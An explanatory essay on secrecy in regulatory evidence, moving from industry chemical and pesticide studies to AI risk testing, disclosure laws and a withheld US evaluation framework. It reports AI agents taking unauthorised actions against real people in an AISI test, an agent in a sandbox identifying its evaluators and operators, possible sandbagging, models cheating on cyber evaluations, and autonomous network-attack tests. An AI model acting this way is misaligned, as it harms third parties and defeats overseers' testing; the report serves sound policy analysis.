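US law has generally demanded more openness from publicly funded researchers than from companies. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, and David Michaels, a public health researcher, argue that this is backwards because companies have a financial interest in the results. They cite a review of articles covering 1,140 biomedical studies, which found that industry-sponsored research was significantly more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. This is a correlation, and companies may tend to sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well. Still, it doesn't support checking public research more strictly than private research.

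The Shelby Amendment does not cover companies' own studies, and the Information Quality Act leaves out many of them. The White House guidelines for the Information Quality Act exempt adjudications, which Wagner and Michaels understand to include decisions on licences and permits, along with the studies that companies submit to get them. The guidelines also exempt confidential business information. Growers' groups could therefore use the act to challenge Tyrone Hayes's findings on atrazine and frogs, but critics of atrazine would have found it much harder to challenge the manufacturer's tests. Of the nine studies in the EPA's database on what happens when animals swallow atrazine, at least eight came from Ciba-Geigy, a predecessor of the manufacturer, Syngenta.

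Wagner and Michaels found other differences. Federal penalties for scientific misconduct applied only to publicly funded research. The EPA's rules on peer review concentrated on the agency's own work. Unlike medical journals, the EPA did not ask companies to say whether the scientists they paid had been free to publish their findings. Ten years later, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Conflict Disclosures for Regulatory Science* reported that most regulatory agencies still did not require such disclosures for private research.

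Confidentiality claims also keep company evidence from outsiders. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main US law on industrial chemicals, health and safety studies should generally be open. But when Wagner and Michaels wrote, a company could usually protect a document by stamping it "confidential", and it faced no penalty for a baseless claim. An EPA employee who wrongly released a trade secret could go to prison for up to a year, so officials had little incentive to challenge these claims.

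A 1992 study of the system found confidentiality claims in more than 90% of the notices that companies filed for new chemicals. Most concerned the chemical's identity, but some covered health and safety studies. More than a fifth of the claims on such studies that the EPA reviewed had no merit. Companies made far fewer claims, sometimes less than half as many, when they had to give reasons upfront. Delay can matter as much as refusal. Environmental groups said they waited three years for confidential documents on genetically engineered products, by which time the EPA had approved the products.

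Since Congress tightened the chemicals law in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. But *‘Trade Secrets’ Keep Journalists, Public in the Dark* (2026), an opinion column from the Society of Environmental Journalists, still describes confidentiality claims as a major obstacle to public knowledge of environmental threats.

Some studies never reach the regulator. The chemicals law requires companies to tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk. In the 1990s the agency threatened tougher enforcement and offered lower penalties to companies that came forward. According to Wagner and Michaels, companies then handed over 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the law's first fifteen years. Many may not have shown serious danger, since a cautious lawyer would advise sending anything doubtful. But the companies already had these studies and released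 them when withholding them risked higher penalties.

Wagner and Michaels want company research to face the same checks as public research, including access to data, peer review and penalties for misconduct. They do not propose that regulators ignore it. A company that insisted on secrecy would pay for extra peer review and random replication of its studies. If a study proved biased or incomplete, the EPA would have to validate all the company's other research until satisfied with its quality.

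Companies have a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. Many of the required tests follow detailed protocols, which limit how far a company can influence the design, and the EPA can inspect the raw data from pesticide tests. It never saw Columbia's raw data on chlorpyrifos. The regulator may therefore have access to a pesticide company's study that the public can't see, while the raw data behind a published university study can be closed to both. This is a reason to put some trust in an individual pesticide test, but Wagner and Michaels point out that a protocol can't stop a company from suppressing an unfavourable result. The American Chemistry Council called disclosure of conflicts of interest a positive step, but denied that most industry research suffered from bias or suppression.

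Even if a public-data rule excluded every closed study, its effects would differ depending on who had the burden of proof. The rule could keep a company from getting a new pesticide approved, but it could also protect a company whose existing pollutant an agency wanted to limit.

### Why companies want secrecy

Secrecy can protect real investments. A safety file may reveal a product's formula or how a company makes it. Companies also worry that a competitor could piece together a trade secret from several harmless-looking documents, which they call the mosaic effect. A company that has paid for years of tests does not want a rival to use the results to get a competing product approved without paying for them.

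The risk of copying is a good reason to protect a company's right to use its data, but a weaker reason to hide the data from scientists. US pesticide law deals with much of this risk by giving the original company exclusive use of some of its data for ten years, and later applicants who rely on its tests may have to compensate it. Chemical companies have also complained about the paperwork needed to justify each confidentiality claim, and have argued that they submit data to inform the EPA, not the public.

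Wagner and Michaels thought the commercial danger of disclosure was often exaggerated. They cite a 1999 report by congressional auditors, in which industry representatives and professionals who gather business intelligence disagreed about how useful environmental filings were to competitors. In two states that asked factories for detailed accounts of the chemicals they used, fewer than 2% claimed confidentiality. Those accounts differ from toxicity studies, so the low figure doesn't settle how sensitive the studies are.

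The pesticide industry itself has objected to secrecy when others held the secret information. In 2002 an official of CropLife America complained about the EPA's use of proprietary computer models in risk assessments. He wrote that without independent validation, the agency's decisions would be challenged as "black box" exercises.

### Two European rules

European law has done more to make companies produce evidence. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), or REACH, requires a company to register most chemicals that it makes or imports in quantities of a tonne or more a year before selling them. This requirement appears under an article headed "No data, no market". The company has to supply more safety information as its volume reaches 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that submits nothing may not sell the chemical, so the regulator does not have to decide what the missing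 data implies.

REACH makes only part of this evidence public. Companies generally submit summaries of their studies, not the full reports. The European Union publishes the result of every toxicity study. It also publishes the summary, unless the company can justify withholding it on commercial grounds. Exact recipes, precise tonnages and customers' names normally stay secret, although officials may release them in an emergency. Outsiders can therefore see what a company says it found, but they usually can't reanalyse the data.

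Requiring data to be submitted has not guaranteed good data. For years, the European Chemicals Agency used software that checked whether the required fields contained text, but not whether the text made sense. In a study completed in 2018, two German agencies found compliant registrations for only 31% of high-volume chemicals, according to Food Packaging Forum. National Law Review reports that the European agency had checked 23% of all registrations by the end of 2024.

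Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that 214 checks by the European Chemicals Agency in 2025 led to 208 requests for more data. The agency tends to check registrations it suspects, so that rate can't be assumed to hold for all registrations. It judged 70% of the replies it received that year to be sufficient. EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, says the agency's latest five-year review notes that registrations have improved. But SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) says the review still lists poor data and late updates among the system's problems.

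The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* goes further for products in the food chain, including pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops. It followed a citizens' petition against glyphosate that objected to the secrecy of industry studies (Ní Chearnaigh, *Piecemeal Transparency*, 2021). The law has applied since March 2021, according to *The European Transparency Regulation*, a guide from ANSES, France's food safety agency.

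Under the 2019 law, a company must tell the European Food Safety Authority about each study it commissions to support an application, including the planned start and finish dates. Laboratories in the EU must report the same studies separately. If the company later leaves a study out of its application without a valid reason, the application is inadmissible. It can reapply with the missing study, but the assessment will not begin for another six months. The reporting requirement addresses a weakness in the disclosure argument, because the regulator knows that the evidence exists.

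Once an application is valid, the authority publishes the studies behind it without waiting for a request. A company can keep certain items confidential, such as its manufacturing process or its suppliers, if it shows that disclosure could do significant harm. It can't use the exceptions for manufacturing methods and product composition to hide information relevant to safety. Competitors may read the studies, but if the company has exclusive rights to the data, they may not use them for their own applications.

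The EPA's 2018 proposal and the European law both use inadmissibility as a penalty, but the proposal applies it to studies and the law applies it to companies' applications. The EPA would have excluded a hospital study because its patient records were closed, even if the study showed that a pollutant was dangerous. The European law rejects a company's application if the company left out its own evidence. The authority can still consider an independent study with confidential data, and it asks the public whether other relevant studies exist.

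The law leaves some gaps. Laboratories outside the EU have to report studies only if their country has an agreement with the EU. The register covers work done to support an application, so a company may not have to list research done for other reasons. The company still pays for the tests and chooses who does them. The EU can commission its own studies to check the evidence, but only in exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results.

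## Why is so much evidence about AI risk not public or reproducible?

Much of the evidence about AI risk comes from experiments on models that companies control. The company decides who may use its model and can change or withdraw it, so outsiders usually need its help to repeat an experiment. Testers often keep their tests private, because some contain dangerous information and others stop working once models have trained on the answers.

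### Four kinds of evidence

Developers test their own models before release. OpenAI reports, for example, that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI used its own test set, and the percentages alone don't show whether the prompts resemble what a skilled attacker would try.

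Outside evaluators use their own tests, but the developer often has to supply the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports how models did on challenges involving real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, so its success rate rose slightly with difficulty. The difficulty labels may not match what models find hard, or there may have been too few challenges for small differences to be meaningful. Testing these explanations would require the results for each challenge.

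Records of real incidents differ from other evidence because nobody planned the incidents. On 28 July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems during a routine hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the test's 122 runs, which covered several models, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it says nobody can buy the models in that configuration. OpenAI has published its own account of this incident and of another, in which a mistake in Irregular's set-up let models reach the internet. Nobody should try to reproduce such an event. The US window-cord rule also relied on reports of incidents that nobody could rerun, and the judges did not object.

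The last kind is research on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Other researchers can run exactly the same model for as long as they like and examine its internals. But open models trail the best closed ones. On cyber tests, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its fuller account, AISI also warned that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

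| Evidence | Who holds it | What an outsider would need to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests before release | The developer | The test questions, the scoring rules, and the same version of the model with the same safeguards |
| Tests by outside evaluators | The evaluator has the tests and results, and the developer has the model | All of the above, plus the same software tools and computing budget |
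| Records of incidents | The developer, whoever was running the model, and sometimes the people affected | The logs, to check the account (a rerun could do harm) |
| Research on open models | The researchers, though anyone can get the model | The researchers' code and test materials, and enough computing power |

Governments hold some test results as well, and the United States classifies part of its own testing.

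### What stops an outsider from rerunning a test

Outsiders can study how the public version of a closed model behaves by sending it prompts through the company's website or paid interface. But they can't find out this way what the model could do with its safeguards removed, which many tests of dangerous capabilities try to measure. They also can't be sure that the company hasn't changed the model since the original test.

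AI models change between versions, which makes tests on them hard to reproduce. Toxicology has less of this problem because a solvent is the same chemical in every laboratory. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, saved later in the model's development but given the same name, completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Developers also test versions they never release, and once they retire a model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it.

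Evaluators keep many test questions secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. If a model can solve 40% of a test's questions on its own and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the rest from a website, it will score 55% (0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60). On a test of hacking skill, that would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Publishing a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests could make the model look safer than it is, because a developer could train it to refuse the published prompts without making it refuse similar ones. So the usual advice to scientists to publish all their materials can make these tests misleading. Publishing a few sample questions shows readers what the test is like but doesn't let them check the score.

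Some material is too dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may include correct answers that would help someone make one. A test on real software may reveal unfixed flaws. Editors and governments faced the same problem over the 2011 bird flu experiments. Secrecy may protect less than it used to, though. AISI has studied whether AI coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

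Chance also makes results hard to reproduce. Models usually generate text partly at random, and when an agent works for hours, an early choice can send it down a different path. If the two Mythos versions had the same underlying success rate, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between their results, 3 out of 10 and 6 out of 10, about a quarter of the time. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An outsider could therefore copy an experiment perfectly and get a different answer. Results also depend on the computing budget. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a university with less money might honestly report that a dangerous model looked harmless.

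Finally, a model may notice that it is being tested. AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This doesn't show that the agent changed its behaviour, but a model that recognises a test could behave better than it would with ordinary users, or deliberately do worse to hide an ability, known as sandbagging. An outsider's copy of the test might contain different clues and so produce different behaviour. Publishing a test's details may also help later models recognise it.

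AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A careful reader can't tell from a score alone whether a model solved the task or found a way round it, and so would want the records of what the model did.

Evaluators could reduce some of these problems by running more attempts and by reporting how many they made, what budget they allowed and which version they tested. But better reporting would not give outsiders access to a model that the company has never released.

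### The Zero Energy test

An evaluator can publish a lot about a test and still leave outsiders unable to repeat it, as a recent British example shows. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported on three OpenAI models that had each tried to take over part of a simulated company network without human help. AISI built the network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy did not contain a deliberate weakness for models to find.

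| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI published a blog post and a technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). From these and from press accounts, including Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the public can learn:

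- which models AISI tested, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra (10 to 13 November), and that it did so with their cyber safeguards off
- how often the models succeeded, how long they took and what they cost
- what the network was like in outline, how it was defended and what the models had to achieve
- what AISI thinks the results can't show, including the effect of a mistake it made in the set-up.

An outsider still could not rerun the test, for two reasons.

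- The model isn't available. AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, and it reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it monitors, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.
- A rerun needs the same network, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure. Someone who built another from the published description would be running a new test. AISI also plans to try other companies' models on Zero Energy, which is a reason not to hand out copies.

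Money is a much smaller obstacle. At the median cost, twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000. An approved user with a similar network could attempt a replication, but a failure to reproduce the result would be hard to interpret, because the model, the safeguards and the network would all differ from those in the original test.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists many of the test's limits. No security staff were watching for intruders. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and AISI had turned off one group of protections that didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker who had already broken into the network would. These are reasons to give the result little weight as a forecast of what would happen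 to a well-defended company. It also doesn't show how the public version behaves with its safeguards on.

The evidence is strong for a narrower claim, that the model usually succeeds on this network. It succeeded in all twelve attempts, which would be surprising if its true success rate were below about 74%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance.

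The configuration error supports the case for openness, because the public knows about it only through AISI. If the institute had missed it, few people elsewhere could have caught it. But checking AISI's most striking claim, that the models carried out original security research, would require full records of the runs, which attackers could also use as instructions. A regulator that may use only reproducible studies would have to ignore the test instead of weighing it with all this in mind.

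### How much developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores large AI developers on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data and risk mitigation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper on the third edition, gives an average score of 40 out of 100 (41 on the project's website), down from 58 the year before. Companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used for training.

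Stanford University (2025) describes three groups among the 13 companies, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year.

The fall in the average overstates how much companies' habits changed. Stanford HAI notes that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the criteria, and the researchers made several of them harder to meet. The drop in companies' cooperation is a better sign of declining openness. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the researchers approached agreed to submit a report on their own practices, compared with 74% in 2024. All nine companies that appeared in both editions prepared reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025.

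Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. This is the most relevant finding for anyone hoping to reproduce a test. The five developers of open models outscored the eight others on average, but two of the five, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26, so releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about everything else. The index measures disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe.

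### What the laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all make developers disclose something about severe risks. California passed its law in 2025. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The EU code, also from 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

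| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the public | A safety framework, and a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments and their results | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
| To government | Summaries of risks from models in internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same kind of summaries every three months, to the Department of Financial Services | The full framework and model reports, to the EU's AI Office |
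| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What developers may keep from the public | Trade secrets, details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything the law requires them to withhold | The same | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |

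The main duties in the two US laws fall on large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind. Both laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly's analysis defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Developers must summarise their assessments of these risks and say how far outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that they can do this in the documents that companies already publish with new models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states' requirements for frameworks and model reports are identical.

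None of this amounts to publishing data, so outsiders are in much the same position as with the EU's chemical registrations. Officials also see some information that outsiders don't. While SB 53 was before the legislature, it was amended so that assessments of models that companies use only internally would go to the state in confidential reports instead of appearing in public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company may use its most advanced model internally for some time before releasing it, and the public may learn very little about the risks during that period. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, though Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

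The RAISE Act requires developers to describe each redaction, justify it where possible, and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk adds that a redaction must be "necessary" for one of the permitted purposes.

### Are the trade-secret exemptions too broad?

Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that this could defeat the purpose of the state laws. If a developer invented an efficient test for dangerous capabilities that rivals could copy once they knew the basic idea, it could lawfully redact the whole procedure, and readers would see the conclusion but be unable to judge it. Companies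 might also redact information that only might qualify as a trade secret, since the bills offered no way to challenge a redaction.

Hattingh wrote about bills in four states as they stood in September 2025, and some details have changed since. But the central objection still applies, because the final California and New York laws still let developers redact trade secrets. He proposes requiring companies to disclose even a trade secret when the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and allowing the state attorney general to contest redactions.

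He also thinks delay could make reform harder. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted after the promise ended. In 2002 another federal court struck down a state law on disclosing cigarette ingredients, finding that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy even without an explicit promise. AI developers who have redacted their reports for years might make the same argument against a stricter law.

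There are also strong reasons for redaction. Hattingh accepts that AI companies have extremely valuable secrets and that the law has good grounds to protect them. A developer that publishes a clever method helps its competitors at its own expense, and they may spend less on safety. Security is an even stronger reason, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help people get round them, and a list of successful jailbreaks would be useful to criminals until the company had fixed every one.

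But these reasons don't justify withholding everything companies might want to withhold. AISI disclosed how many times it ran each model, with which safeguards and at what cost, without giving away a safeguard or a trade secret. A developer could normally do the same for its own tests. When it redacts facts like these, it should have to give a specific reason.

In Europe the argument is partly about what regulators may see. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that this lets companies stall by asserting that something is secret, while officials must show that they strictly need it. Gauci gives no example of an AI company doing this under the Act, and Article 78 also requires that confidentiality not hinder enforcement. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled, in a data protection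 case about credit scoring, that a company can't use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain an automated decision, and that a regulator or court must weigh the claim. Gauci wants the same approach for AI, with secure facilities where officials can examine confidential material. Showing a secret to a regulator that must keep it carries much less commercial risk than publishing it.

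### Who holds the contested data

In the best-known environmental disputes, independent researchers held the data. Harvard had the Six Cities records and Columbia had the chlorpyrifos data. Both cited participants' privacy as the reason for withholding their data, and neither gained a commercial advantage by doing so.

With AI, the regulated company often holds the contested evidence, including the model's weights, unreleased versions and the results of its own tests. Even an independent evaluator may depend on the company for access. AISI, for example, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a voluntary collaboration. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could offer less access next time.

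A strict public-data rule would therefore let the company decide which evidence counts. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for dangerous capabilities, and two give alarming results. It publishes complete data for the other eight and withholds the data for those two, citing security or trade secrecy. Even if the regulator had read all ten reports in confidence, it could rely only on the eight reassuring ones. In California, officials would receive confidential summaries of catastrophic risk but could not base a regulation on them. This is a prediction, because neither state's law nor the EU code contains such a rule.

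The contrast with the environmental cases is only partial. Pesticide makers have always held most of the tests on their own products, and governments, academics and people harmed by incidents hold some of the evidence about AI. If the law required developers to prove a model was safe before selling it, a public-data rule could also work against them, because their unpublished safety tests would no longer count. But California and New York let companies release models without the state's approval, so developers don't need those tests to count. Outside reviewers can check some unpublished company reports, but a strict rule would exclude the underlying evidence whatever the reviewers concluded.

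Regulators would still have the research on open models, but relying on it could distort their view. Open models would look riskier than closed ones simply because outsiders can examine them, and the evidence would arrive late. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, never completed Zero Energy, but in November GPT-6.2 Astra completed it every time. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, a regulator who could use only public evidence might not learn of a jump like that until the spring of 2027.

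## What happens when a government keeps its own AI findings secret?

Governments can examine AI models that other outsiders never get to examine, because developers will lend them unreleased versions with the safeguards switched off. When a government publishes its findings, legislators, courts and researchers can use them without relying on the company's own account. In 2026 the United States expanded this kind of testing and made more of it secret. Some of the secrecy comes from a public presidential order, and the rest is known mainly from press reports and a lawsuit.

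### The order and the reported halt

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Under that name, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 it reached agreements with three more developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI would test these companies' models in classified environments, with safeguards reduced or removed, so some of its work was already going out of public view before the president signed anything.

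On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to Mondaq, the order responded to a new generation of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Section 3 of the order does three things.

- Section 3(a) tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process". It will measure how good models are at hacking and set the threshold above which one counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
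- Section 3(b) tells them to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order does not call this framework classified, and it does not require anyone to publish it.
- Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The classification applies to tests of cyber capabilities, not to tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so it is narrower than some accounts suggest. The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners", the organisations chosen for early access, so the public might wait longer. Press reports instead describe the 30 days as coming before the model's public release.

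The ban on licensing is narrow too, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the government used one of them ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Within ninety minutes, access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was suspended worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which a non-profit group filed in a later lawsuit. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. A complaint gives one side's account, but *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the government effectively took both models off the market and then worked with Anthropic on their security.

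The instruction that CAISI stop publishing is known from the press. The order itself never mentions CAISI or tells anyone to stop publishing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 26 June about "reports" that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, citing a *Wall Street Journal* story of 9 June. He supported the NSA's involvement and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

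### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not say what was in it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the text with these and other companies, and it emerged that the White House did not plan to publish it.

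Outsiders know about the contents from people briefed at those meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments and log who used them. Open models are exempt, though *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering adding them.

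Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government first produced 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). On 30 October the government listed 30 more records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and says it came despite a September agreement with the group.

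| Withheld record | Exemptions claimed | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 | National security, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority, seven pages | 5 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may have early access, 46 pages | 1, 3 and 4 | National security, information protected by another statute, and confidential commercial information |

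The first row is hard to reconcile with what the official said in August. Exemption 1 protects only properly classified records, yet the official had described the framework as unclassified. Either someone classified it later or the official spoke imprecisely. Using Exemption 5 is also open to challenge, since it mostly protects advice given before a decision. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told Mitchell that final agency decisions like this are "textbook public records". As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

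Part of the secrecy is commercial. The government says it drew up the lists of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted, so the same records are both classified and proprietary. If the government released them, a competitor might learn who a developer's customers are, and a foreign spy agency might learn which organisations have a powerful hacking tool.

### What the centre still publishes

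NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes several dated after the reported halt, some under a new name. Leong (2026) reports in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* that Trump ordered a change of terminology from AI to "Super Intelligence" in late September. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, but does not require the center to publish them.

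On 17 July the centre released NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with Britain's AISI, followed six days later and covers another Chinese model. The list also has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The other recent items are guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

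The list includes no separate report on an American model since June, but this pattern began before the halt. CAISI's evaluations of named models in the year before the order, such as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, were also about Chinese models. The joint pre-deployment test with Britain on the list dates from before the institute became CAISI. It is therefore unclear whether the halt prevented any reports on American models.

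The centre has also published some of its results on American models. The GLM-5.2 report includes scores for three such models, for comparison, with some of their safeguards switched off. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in attacking 41 recently discovered flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score |
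|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21.4% |

One might have expected the June order to hide cyber findings like these. They appeared because ExploitBench is a public test that Carnegie Mellon University researchers developed, and because the order classifies a particular benchmarking process, not every measurement of hacking skill. The written findings on Kimi K3 are less specific. They give an average of 17 of 32 steps completed in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", but don't name those models.

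Publication lets outsiders notice small problems. The Kimi K3 assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while the other published figure is 21.4%. The difference may come from how the two institutes ran the test, and it changes no conclusion, but researchers can ask about it, which they couldn't do if the scores were classified.

The centre's pages don't include a reason for the missing reports on American models. The order would explain secrecy about the NSA-led cyber process, but not why the centre published nothing separate on, say, how accurately an American model answers questions about pathogens. The developers' agreements might restrict publication, or officials might prefer to share results privately. Britain's AISI published its results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December, so neither obstacle is inevitable.

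### Hiding a benchmark and hiding a procedure

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the tests could help attackers, let models learn the answers, and reveal the exact threshold, so that a developer could tune a model to score just below it. A government may also want to know what a new model can do before its adversaries find out. Semafor's technology columnist thinks a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, but argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start. The columnist says this could help with both attack and defence, and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway".

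CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how a hidden test can be useful. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI tested it on PortBench, a non-public test in which models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6. Because nobody could have trained on the test, it was a better check on Z.ai's claim than a public benchmark would have been. CAISI also published the scores, described the task and explained its set-up, so readers know what the test measured even though they can't rerun it.

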